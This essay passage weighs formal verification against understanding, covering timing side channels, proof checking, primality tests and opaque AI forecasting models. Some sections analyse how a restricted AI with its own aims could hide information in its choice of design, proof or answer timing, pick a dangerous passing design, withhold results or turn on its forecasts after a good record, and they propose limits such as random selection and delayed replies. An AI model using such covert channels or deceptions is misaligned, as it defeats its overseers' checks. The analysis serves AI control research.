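They also found a leak that nobody had described before, through a counter that records how many instructions the processor has completed. Defences that had worked very well on processors a few generations older were weaker on new ones, although the kernel's proof was still valid.

### What experts missed

The people who missed these leaks often understood their programs very well, although critics say that people who understand a result will notice its side effects. For example, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, already knew about one timing attack and had rewritten the relevant code to take the same time in every case. Cock and colleagues measured the new version on an ARM processor and found that it still leaked considerably.

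They got better results by leaving the code unchanged and having the operating system hold back each reply until a set time had passed. This added 10 microseconds to each reply, compared with 60 for OpenSSL's own fix. The method doesn't require understanding the program, so it would work equally well for one that nobody understands.

Kyber is an encryption method that the United States has adopted as a standard because it should resist attacks by quantum computers. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) explain that the official reference code divided secret numbers, and that on some processors the time a division takes depends on the numbers. The researchers recovered secret keys within a few hours using one group of divisions and within minutes using another. The experts who wrote the code had tried to make its running time independent of secret data. The competition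 that selected Kyber began in 2016, but the flaw became public only in December 2023.

The way researchers found the problem partly supports the critics, because they did it by working through the solution. Three noticed it while writing a formally verified version of Kyber, and Daniel Bernstein noticed it independently while analysing the reference code. But even close reading was not enough to find every leak. The code's maintainers removed the first group of divisions on 1 December, and other researchers did not announce until 30 December that more divisions in the same code were leaking secrets. Bernstein and colleagues have since adapted a testing tool to flag these operations automatically and run it on more than 1,000 pieces of cryptographic software.

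Knowing what kind of effect to look for seems to have mattered more than understanding the particular program. Division times are a property of processors, not of Kyber. Once people know of such an effect, they can measure it or write a tool to search for it without understanding the result. Timing was also a fairly easy case, because security researchers had been studying unintended leaks for decades.

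The critics have a better argument about effects that nobody has thought of yet. A person who understands a design can ask what each part is for, and would notice an aerial that didn't belong in an oscillator, but people can't make this check on a design they don't understand.

### Adding time to the proof

People can add an effect to the model once they know about it, but this may take years. Sison explains that the usual contract between hardware and software covers what each instruction does, but not how long it takes. Some common processors also lack an instruction to clear all the internal state through which one program can slow down another. No kernel can close every timing leak on these processors, however well its developers understand the leaks.

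Researchers tried to make up for a missing instruction by filling the cache with other data. *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a progress report from September 2026 (Sison, 2026), explains that this method still leaked information in some cases. To prove that it worked, Sison's team would also have needed to know how the manufacturer's cache decides which data to discard. They now use an experimental processor that has the missing features.

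The proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks was still unfinished at that point. The team first planned to have the existing model record every memory address that the kernel touches. Many older proofs relied on certain operations changing nothing, but those operations would now change the record. Sison counted about 685 breakages, on top of those the team had already repaired. AI could probably do much of this repair, which would make it easier to add a newly discovered effect to a proof.

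### The choice among designs that pass

Thompson's scoring rule rewarded a large difference between the two output voltages, regardless of which tone produced the higher one. The best circuit gave 5 volts for the low tone at generation 1,100, but for the high tone by generation 2,800. This reversal had no effect on the score, but it would have mattered to anyone who had connected other equipment to the output.

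Evolution produced that result without purpose. An AI with its own aims could deliberately use the same kind of freedom to pick whichever design suited it among those that meet the specification, or to hide information in its answer. A human-blind system would have less use for hidden messages, since it has no model of a reader, but it could still pick a design for its physical effects.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a remedy. The AI's solution must come with proofs that it is correct and that no other solution is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information.

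More generally, a choice among *N* possibilities carries at most

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}.$$

If 1,024 designs pass the check and the AI must return one of them, its choice can carry up to 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Longer results can carry much more. If each of the 50,000 lines in the dam's program could be written in two equally good ways, the choices could carry 50,000 bits, enough to store about a thousand words of English.

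The number of bits measures how much the AI controls, not how much harm it can do. If one of the 1,024 designs is dangerous, 10 bits are enough for the AI to pick it every time, whereas a random choice would pick it about once in a thousand times. People could therefore have the AI list every passing design and then choose one at random, though they would need a proof that the list was complete. If the only passing design is dangerous, the specification is at fault.

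The one-bit limit holds only if the AI has no other choices. If it can answer at any second within an hour or decline, it has 3,601 options, which is almost 12 bits. The users can restore the limit by holding every answer until the hour is over, much as Cock's team delayed replies to hide timing differences.

The AI is also free to choose among proofs, because even a unique solution usually has many valid ones. People can deal with this by storing the proofs but letting only checkers read them. Repeated use is harder to deal with, because a thousand questions give the AI up to a thousand bits of freedom even if each has only one acceptable answer.

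### When only one answer is possible

Some problems have only one correct answer. The list [3, 1, 2] has a single sorted version, and every whole number above 1 has a single list of prime factors in increasing order. But there are endlessly many correct sorting programs. Users can therefore sometimes ensure that only one answer is correct by asking the AI for the sorted list instead of a program that sorts.

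If they do need a program, they can add a rule that selects one of the passing versions, such as the shortest-answer rule proposed for the proof oracle. But it is hard to prove that nothing shorter passes. There are about 10³⁰ possible programs shorter than 100 bits, and the dam's program is far longer. An AI may find a clever argument that rules out all the shorter ones, but no general method can find the shortest program for every task. The AI would often have to decline because it couldn't prove that its answer was unique.

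A rule like this can also make the result worse. The shortest program may be slow, and it will leave out any precaution that the specification doesn't require. The shortest password checker may well stop at the first wrong letter. Demanding a particular solution makes the search harder as well. Thompson recommended leaving evolution as many ways to succeed as possible, because "the more solutions there are, the easier they are to find".

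Ammann also suggests a weaker requirement, which limits the information in the AI's choice without reducing it to one bit. The water company could ask the AI for gate settings every hour instead of a program. Suppose the dam has three gates, each of which can open by up to 500 centimetres. In steps of one centimetre, each gate has 501 settings, so the choice carries at most

$$3 \times \log_2 501 \approx 26.9 \text{ bits}.$$

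If the gates are set in steps of 50 centimetres, each has 11 settings, and the maximum falls to 10.4 bits. A simple program could round the AI's settings to the nearest step before the checker examines them. The company wouldn't need a proof about other solutions, because the format sets the limit.

But 10.4 bits an hour adds up to about 91,000 bits a year, more than the 50,000 in the dam program example. The AI could also base each choice on what it had observed since the last one. Asking the AI once for a program may therefore give it less control than asking it for small decisions every hour.

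A specification that only one program can meet does not prevent physical effects that the model leaves out. If exactly one program had met the company's specification and it moved the gates hundreds of times a day, the AI could not have offered another, but the motors would still have worn out.

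## What understanding adds to knowing that a result is true

The critics' claims about relevance and reuse would apply even to a flawless result. If a restricted AI gave the water company a perfect program for its dam, the engineers might still learn nothing that would help them with another dam.

Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, when computers first produced proofs too long for anyone to read in full.

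### Four accounts of a proof that nobody follows

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described a proof as a message in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). A mathematician who finds a proof explains it to a colleague and then writes it up. Readers put it in their own words, generalise it and use it in other fields, and after enough of this they regard the theorem as established. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody can do the same with thousands of lines of formal proof about a program, and concluded that "unless they can be read, understood, and refined, the verifications are worthless".

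De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group that announced contradictory results about the same topological object. Both proofs involved long calculations, and when the groups exchanged them, neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered its proof only after a third group reached the American answer. De Millo and colleagues took this as evidence that a proof does little by itself to raise confidence. The story is at least as good an argument for using a proof checker, which would have rejected one of the two proofs.

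They also predicted that an automatic verifier would never approve a real program, which no longer holds now that Claude has produced proofs for 123 software libraries. But they argued that even with this approval, a programmer would know only that the program was provably correct, not how dependable it was, within what limits it worked, or what happened beyond them. They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which people who believe that a system can't fail remove its precautions, so that any failure is much worse. The designers of Euclid, a programming language, had made no special provision for errors in running programs because they expected people to verify every program. A water company that trusted its proof might likewise decide that the dam no longer needed an emergency spillway.

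The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered them at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but presented a false choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked, also in 1979, what kind of knowledge an unreadable proof provides. Three years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. Tymoczko held that proofs are convincing, that people can survey them from beginning to end, and that mathematicians could in principle write them in a formal language. Because nobody could survey Appel and Haken's proof, mathematicians were relying on an observation of what a machine had done, and he concluded that they knew the theorem partly by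 experiment. Fetzer later made a similar argument about running programs.

On this account, a correct proof that nobody follows still gives people knowledge, but of a less certain kind. The difference seems smaller than Tymoczko thought, because someone who reads a long proof also relies on memory and eyesight. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that a proof in a proof assistant is already formal, and that machines accept proofs much less readily than mathematicians do. Some of these proofs are also easy to survey, because they use languages designed to be readable. An AI's proof may be formal and convincing but hard to survey.

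In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston thought that the argument over the four-colour theorem came from people's desire to understand it and had little to do with whether it was true. He compared them to new computer users who print the first 10,000 primes and then realise they didn't really want the list. In his view, mathematicians' job is to produce human understanding, so a correct proof that nobody follows leaves most of that job undone. Cook writes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that everyone accepts the four-colour theorem, but that no proof has yet let a reader see why four colours are enough.

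Mathematicians have quoted Thurston a great deal in 2026, often without giving the context. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recalls that his essay was a defence of his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics, citing his geometrization theorem, whose proof he never published in full. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they warned him against generalizing from his own extraordinary ability to other people. *As Thurston Says* contrasts his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who work with computers and describe mathematics very differently.

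One of Thurston's examples is a problem for his argument. He noted that experts quickly believed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Reviewers then found a serious gap, which took about a year to repair. The experts' understanding was good evidence that the approach would work, but not that the proof was complete.

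The account that is easiest to apply to AI comes from Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*. He treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, and can also find other proofs like it. He illustrates this with a fact about sums of two squares. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are such sums, and so is their product, 65 = 8² + 1². This always works, because

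$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2.$$

Anyone can check the first proof by multiplying out the brackets, but Avigad says that it leaves the result mysterious. His second proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. The norm of such a number is *a*² + *b*², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. So when two sums of two squares are multiplied, the result is also a sum of two squares.

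The second proof is more useful when somebody asks a new question, such as whether numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*² behave the same way. They do, and almost the same argument proves it, with the square root of −2 in place of *i*. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². A person who had only multiplied out the first formula would have to start again. They also couldn't assume that every variation is true, since 3 and 5 are both sums of three squares (1 + 1 + 1 and 4 + 1 + 0) but 15 isn't.

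Avigad deliberately leaves open who or what has these abilities, and he includes neural networks and whole communities of mathematicians. So an AI may, in his sense, understand its own proof quite well even if nobody else follows it. The practical question is then whether people need these abilities themselves or can rely on a system that has them.

### Using a theorem for its truth alone

People can do a great deal without understanding. De Millo and colleagues mention that programmers used the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm for years because it worked much better than the original version, before anybody proved why.

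A test for prime numbers is a clearer example, because its users rely on a theorem. To test an odd number *n*, divide *n* − 1 by 2 until the result, *d*, is odd. Then choose a base *a* and find the remainders when *n* divides

$$a^d,\; a^{2d},\; a^{4d},\; \ldots,\; a^{(n-1)/2}.$$

If *n* is prime, then for every base from 2 to *n* − 1, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is *n* − 1. If neither is true for some base, *n* is not prime. For example, when *n* is 15, *d* is 7. With base 2, the only power to check is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 8. Since 8 is neither 1 nor 14, the test proves that 15 is not prime without finding its factors.

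But some composite numbers pass the test for some bases. For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89, yet it passes with base 2 and fails only with other bases, such as 3. To be certain that a number is prime, a user needs to know how many bases to try.

Miller (1976), in *Riemann's Hypothesis and Tests for Primality*, found a fast way to be certain, assuming an extended version of the Riemann hypothesis. Eric Bach later gave an exact limit, which PrimePages' *Miller's test* states as follows. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true and *n* passes for every base *a* with

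$$1 < a < 2(\ln n)^2,$$

then *n* is prime. For 2,047, the limit is about 116. A 1,024-bit number, which has more than 300 digits, has a natural logarithm of about 710, so the user must try about a million bases.

This test relies on the version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Alpöge's proof covers these functions too, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A number that passes the test is therefore prime, without assuming the hypothesis. Users of the test only need to know that the millions of lines of proof are correct.

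The practical gain is small. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena gave mathematicians a fast test that needs no unproved hypothesis. Programmers can also test a number with randomly chosen bases. According to a theorem in *Four Primality Testing Algorithms*, a composite number above 9 passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases, so the chance that it passes for 40 random ones is less than one in 10²⁴. Trying a million bases takes about 25,000 times as much work as trying 40. But the example shows that knowing a theorem is true can be enough by itself, and many other theorems in number theory were also first stated on the condition that the same hypothesis is true.

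Truth alone can also remove support. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the kind of SAT problem whose clauses have at most three alternatives each. It said that for some constant *c* > 0, every program needs at least

$$2^{cn} \text{ steps}$$

on some problems with *n* variables. Computer scientists had proved many theorems of the form "if this hypothesis is true, no program can solve that other problem quickly". In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, with a proof that Lean had checked. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that many hardness results lost their support as a consequence. The theorems are still true, but they no longer give anyone a reason to think that the other problems are hard. Anyone relying on one of them could know this on the day of the announcement, without following the refutation.

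### What the truth alone leaves out

Miller's original theorem was not quite usable because it didn't tell a user where to stop testing. According to PrimePages' *Finding primes & proving primality*, Miller gave the limit only as some fixed multiple of (ln *n*)², without saying which multiple. Joseph Oesterlé gave the multiple as 70 in 1979, which means testing about 35 million bases for a 1,024-bit number, and Bach later reduced the multiple to 2.

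A user who knows how the proof works can reduce the work further. For most composite numbers, the proof relies on a base at which a function called the Jacobi symbol is not equal to 1. The function's value at 6 is its value at 2 times its value at 3, so if it equals 1 at both 2 and 3, it also equals 1 at 6. In the same way, the smallest base at which it does not equal 1 must be prime, so the user only needs to try prime bases. Daniel Bernstein's table of primality tests includes a version that uses only prime bases, up to the square of the number of binary digits. For a 1,024-bit number, that leaves about 82,000 bases instead of a million.

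Lenstra (1979), in *Miller's Primality Test*, also showed that the test only needs the generalised Riemann hypothesis to hold for L-functions built from the Jacobi symbol and a number *d* that is either prime or a product of two primes. While the hypothesis was unproved, this made the test safer to rely on, since a counterexample among other L-functions would not have affected it.

Defenders of checking can reply that each of these improvements is itself a theorem, so a user could ask a restricted AI for the smallest multiple that works, a proof that prime bases are enough, and the weakest hypothesis that will do. A capable AI might well supply all three without anyone needing to understand the proofs. This is a good reply, but somebody has to think of the questions. Asking for an explicit number is obvious, but asking about prime bases comes much more naturally to a person who has seen what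 the function does to 6. This is a small example of Bob's complaint that the hard part of his work is deciding which theorems to prove.

Similarly, a user can judge a theorem's relevance from a good statement of it, but understanding a proof helps people arrive at such a statement. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, recall Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame with flat sides can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians took about a century to work out exactly which solids the formula covers. One well-known proof removes a face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, and anyone who follows it can see that this won't work for a frame. An exact statement would also warn the user, because it would exclude frames.

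Knowing only that a result is true makes it hard to tell which open questions have come within reach. Once computer scientists knew that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false, they could withdraw old claims of hardness. But they had to study the new algorithm to find out which other problems now have faster programs, and whether those programs are fast enough to matter. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so they did not have to work from the machine's version for long.

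*To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Kevin Buzzard, 2026) repeats a purer example from the mathematician Peter Scholze. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation. Its rank is roughly how many independent solutions in fractions it takes to generate all the others, and mathematicians compete to find curves of high rank. The curve of rank 29 came with a geometric explanation. The new curves of ranks 30 and 31 came only with equations, and Scholze said that nobody had really learned anything from them. The record rose from 30 to 31 without an explanation, but people still had no idea how to look for a curve of rank 32.

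*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises Terence Tao's observation that when AI solves a problem, the person who prompted it often can't answer questions or give a talk about the solution. According to Tao, fewer seminars and collaborations follow, and few newcomers join the field.

Mathematicians may leave a field even when its new proofs are correct and at least one person understands them. In the 1970s, Thurston proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising each other to stay out of it because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston believed that plenty of interesting and approachable questions remained. He attributed the departures to papers that outsiders found hard to follow and to his own mistaken belief that people mainly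 wanted answers.

### The dispute over "a single bit"

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that offered full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper on social processes, responded by attacking the whole approach. They argue that a checked proof nobody can read transmits "a single bit", verified or not verified, and compare it to knowing the trillionth digit of π. If a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from a manuscript, they write, its usefulness is effectively zero.

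Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years to formalise, cares instead that mathematics is consistent and provides "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". A formal proof can provide that reliability in full even if nobody reads it.

DeMillo and Lipton are right that the check yields one bit, but how useful that bit is depends on the question. Whether a number is prime is also one bit, and the security of an encryption key may depend on it. They argue that nobody systematically goes back to remove the "if" from conditional theorems, and that the interesting ones stay valid whether or not the conjecture is true. That is correct for a mathematician studying Miller's theorem, but a programmer who tests a number wants to know whether it is prime without having to assume a conjecture.

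They have a stronger argument about attention. Producing a manuscript now takes almost no effort, while reading one takes as long as ever, so people may be less able to find the valuable results among so many. They suggest that an AI company choose one important theorem and send somebody to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, defend the definitions and answer questions. The speaker could do much of this even if nobody understood the proof, because questions about definitions and importance concern the theorem's statement. The only question the speaker could not answer is why the theorem is true.

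The history of calculus shows how productive understanding can be without verification, which if anything supports Thurston. People used calculus for more than a century before anyone made it rigorous, and Newton's successors understood the method well enough to adapt it to new problems. Yu and Jia describe an "accelerationist" who is happy to let machines lead and who cites this history, which is another argument on Hales's side. It is weaker than it looks, because people who receive an unreadable certificate have a proof but no method they can adapt.

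People who disagree about the value of understanding mostly want different things from a theorem. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that what machines produce was always the residue of mathematical work rather than its product. That may be true for mathematicians, but the residue is the useful part for an engineer who needs to know that a bridge equation is correct.

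### Which losses make people less safe

A person who uses Miller's test on one number is no less safe for not understanding the proof. The same is true of the water company as long as its dam, surroundings and needs haven't changed since it wrote the specification. Fewer seminars, fewer students and less satisfaction are real losses, but they don't make the lake more likely to overflow.

The Titanic effect threatens safety, but understanding does little to remedy it. People who understand a system well may be even more tempted to remove its precautions. The company can keep its spillway regardless of what it thinks of the proof.

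Being unable to adapt a result matters more when conditions change. Suppose the company learns that the inflow can reach 320 cubic metres a second, but its model allowed at most 300. An engineer who understood the program might know that it could handle the higher inflow. Without that knowledge, the company can change the number in the model and ask the AI for a new proof that the same program is safe. If the AI doesn't produce one, the program may still be safe, but the company no longer has a guarantee. It would have to switch to a simple controller, or ask for a different program and wait. This is mainly an inconvenience if the simple controller is safe and the AI is still available. It is dangerous if the device has no safe fallback, or if people have stopped trusting the AI and can't repair the device themselves.

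When people can't understand a result, they can't tell what else the method behind it can do, and this may be the most serious loss for safety. Suppose a restricted AI breaks a widely used form of encryption and returns a decryption program that nobody can follow. Anyone can confirm that the program works by giving it encrypted messages, so people know at once that they must replace that form of encryption. But they don't know whether the attack depends on a peculiarity of that form or on a weakness that a dozen others share, including the planned replacement.

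They could ask the AI to attack the others. Each successful attack would come with a program they could test, but a failure would prove nothing, since the AI might have stopped too soon or withheld an attack. Proving that no fast attack exists is usually far beyond what mathematicians can do, and many of the theorems that gave indirect evidence of hardness lost their support in October 2026. A cryptographer who understood the first attack could check whether the same idea applied to the replacement. This would not prove the replacement secure, but it could stop people from moving their secrets to a method with the same weakness.

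## Scientific predictions without understanding

The water company's proof assumes that no more than 300 cubic metres a second will ever flow into the lake. Hydrologists have to supply that number from measurements, and no certificate can confirm it. In empirical science, people judge a prediction by the track record of the method that produced it, or they test a design in a simulation.

A method's track record gives people less assurance than a proof does. They can check a proof before they use the result, but they can't confirm a forecast that a hurricane will hit Florida on Friday until Friday. Until then, they have to rely on how well the same method predicted earlier storms. They can also check a proof without knowing where it came from, while a track record is only evidence about one method under certain conditions. An AI with its own aims could make honest forecasts for years and then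 make a false one when it mattered most.

### Hurricane forecasts without equations

Conventional hurricane models solve equations for the movement and heat of the air. Google DeepMind's model doesn't use those equations. According to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of data about the global atmosphere and from records of nearly 5,000 storms. It can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so forecasters now get 1,000 scenarios for each storm.

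Google DeepMind published its results in *Nature* in August 2026. The model's three-day forecasts of storms from 2023 and 2024 were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It uses data at a resolution of 28 kilometres, much coarser than meteorologists thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength, and a smaller version does well even at 111 kilometres. The company calls the reason for this accuracy an open research question.

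The US National Hurricane Center keeps an independent record. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define the skill of a forecast as

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b},$$

where *e*_f is the forecast's error and *e*_b is the error of a simple baseline, which uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but nothing about the current atmosphere. In 2025, the center's official two-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed a storm's position by 53.4 nautical miles on average. Their skill was 72 percent, so the baseline must have missed by about 190.

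DeepMind's model did slightly better than these official forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat them from two to five days ahead, even though the official forecasts there set accuracy records that year. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that the model's lead had grown by early September 2026, when its five-day errors were as much as 30 percent smaller than the center's. It predicted the strength of storms only about as well as the center did.

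This is a very good record, but the 2025 Atlantic figures come from only 13 storms, and the comparison with DeepMind's model leaves out the first two. The 240 forecasts of those storms aren't 240 independent tests, because forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm often share the same errors.

Physics-based and AI models disagreed about Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October 2026. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, describes how two leading physics-based systems predicted a landfall too far west and at least a day too late, despite being based on a theory of the atmosphere. DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, more than three days ahead.

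An AI model that predicts one quantity well may predict another badly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has an AI model that predicts the paths of storms well, but ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* reports that a version trained in the same way greatly underestimates their strength. Meteorologists found and fixed this serious fault without having to understand the model. They found it by measuring the errors, and ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second AI system that learns what errors the first one tends to make and corrects them. In tests on storms from 2025, the correction cut the error in strength to about a third of its previous size.

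### What it means to understand a phenomenon

Many forecasters are still uneasy. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says that "we like to know *why* you're getting the right answer", and that he doesn't know why DeepMind's model does.

The philosopher Henk de Regt has an account of what is missing. In his view, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. They understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with an intelligible theory that is consistent and fits the evidence. His standard example is a gas in a closed container. Someone who thinks of the gas as moving molecules can see, without a formula, that heating it will make the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. Like Avigad's account of mathematical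 understanding, de Regt's is about what people can do.

By this standard, forecasters understand hurricanes fairly well. They know that storms draw energy from warm water and tend to be torn apart by winds that change sharply with height. But nobody can tell what DeepMind's model will predict without running it. Although a run takes less than a minute, it gives no reason to trust the forecast when the weather is unlike anything in the record. A forecaster who understands storms can at least notice when a forecast makes no physical sense.

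In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues start from de Regt's ideas. They argue that scientists wouldn't be satisfied with an oracle that made perfect predictions, and describe three ways AI could help scientists understand more. It could act as a computational microscope, showing details that experiments can't reach, such as the movements of single molecules. It could be a source of inspiration, by producing surprising results that people then work out for themselves. Or it could be an agent of understanding, which grasps a new idea itself and can explain it to people. They wrote that no such agent existed yet.

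DeepMind's model does none of these things when the center uses it for a forecast. It works as the oracle, and people want an oracle when they are deciding which towns to evacuate.

### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. They simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's law of gravity and trained a neural network on 10 million of these simulations. The network then predicted planets' positions in solar systems that were not in its training data, scoring above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

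Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Vafa and colleagues gave their network some further training, this time to predict the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they showed it the true force at 1 percent of the points. A network that already relied on masses and distances should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. On five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

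$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)),$$

in which distance makes no difference at all. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to Newton's law every time.

Anyone who only wanted to know where such planets would be next week could have used the network safely. But its near-perfect score was no evidence that it could answer a different question about the same planets, or make predictions for different kinds of solar system. The simulations left out the pull of planets on one another because it is tiny next to the pull of a sun. An astronomer who knows Newton's law can add that pull for a system with two giant planets close together, but the network was never trained on examples that include it.

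Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that the failure was not inevitable. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication of which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network then fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it began to compute forces. The last two positions are enough for this, because over a short time Δ*t*

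$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) - \frac{GM\,\vec r(t)}{|\vec r(t)|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of a sun of mass *M*, where *G* is the gravitational constant.

Both networks could predict undisturbed orbits very accurately, but their predictions would differ if a collision knocked a planet off course. A network that computes forces could predict the new orbit from the planet's new position and speed, while one that fits an ellipse to a long history would still be using positions from before the collision. Liu and colleagues could tell the networks apart because they knew which law to look for. Scientists who use AI in a field with no accepted theory don't know this, so they would have to test the network under new conditions or work out what it computes.

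### Designs that pass a simulation

People can test a design in a simulation before they build it. This is closer to checking a certificate than to relying on the producer's track record, because it tests the design itself. The simulator takes the place of the world model, but each run covers only the conditions someone chose.

Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a simulator to search for better gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers and mirrors to measure tiny distortions of space. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) presents 50 designs that, in simulation, outperform the best ones by human experts. The version published in 2025 estimates that these designs could let astronomers observe up to 50 times as much of the universe. Krenn and colleagues think the approach will work wherever there is a huge number of possible designs, a reliable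 and fairly fast simulator, and a well-defined goal. The last two conditions resemble the premises about the world model and the specification, and they are easier to meet in optics than for a river or a hospital.

The designs looked very strange at first, but after removing unnecessary parts, the researchers could work out the principles behind them and connect these to known physics.

In 2024, a group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University reported in *Nature Communications* that it had used AI to design wireless chips. Engineers normally build the metal structures on such chips from familiar shapes. The AI could use any pattern, and within minutes it returned patterns that looked random. Sengupta said the patterns can work better, though people can't really understand them. The method also produced some faulty designs, which engineers had to correct.

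The Princeton group made its search this fast by replacing most of the slow electromagnetic simulation with a neural network that predicts its outcome. The only reason to trust the network is its past accuracy, but engineers can check the final design with a full simulation, then make the chip and measure it. A faulty chip costs them fairly little. A large gravitational-wave detector takes years to build and can cost more than a billion dollars, so physicists have a much better reason to find out why a design works before they commit to it. If they know which effect the design relies on, they can test that effect in a laboratory first.

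### The illusion of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They were particularly worried that scientists wouldn't notice. A scientist whose tool predicts a phenomenon accurately may believe they can explain that phenomenon. They may also think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only the ones that suit the tool. And they may treat the tool's output as neutral when it reflects the choices of the people who built it. If a whole field adopts the same tools, few people who work differently will be left to point out these mistakes.

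Older psychology research supports some of this. People tend to think they understand everyday objects such as zips until they have to explain how one works. In experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, people reported understanding an invented natural phenomenon better after reading that scientists had explained it, even though they had not seen the explanation.

The hurricane forecasters are a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument. They use an opaque model every day and openly admit that they don't know why it works. Scientists have always relied on instruments and colleagues whose work they couldn't fully explain, usually without harm. But the forecasters spent decades with physics-based models, so they know what an explanation of a storm looks like. People who have only ever used the AI model might find it harder to notice that an explanation is missing. The orbit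 network shows how easily the mistake could happen, since many people who saw a score of 0.9999 would conclude that the network had learned about gravity.

Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues tested a related claim in *Nature* in 2026, using about 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but the range of topics they studied was almost 5 percent narrower. This fits the prediction that AI tools would narrow research, but it doesn't show whether the scientists overestimated their understanding. To find out, researchers would have to ask scientists to rate how well they understand a phenomenon, let some of them use a predictive tool, and then compare the ratings with the explanations they can give.

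### When a good record is enough

Hurricane forecasting suits an opaque model. Forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right, so they would soon notice if the model got worse. Forecasters and evacuation planners also allow for errors, since the National Hurricane Center's five-day Atlantic forecasts missed by an average of 162 nautical miles in 2025. The center also blends several models, some of them based on physics, so it doesn't depend on any single one.

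eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) describes how climate change is making hurricanes stronger, wetter and slower, while the AI model learned from past storms. The model has forecast well so far. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports a very strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that changes weather around the world, with only one hurricane in the Atlantic and a record number of storms in the Pacific. But earlier El Niños would have been in the training data. A storm unlike any before it would be a harder test, and the model's first bad forecast might be for a storm where accuracy mattered.

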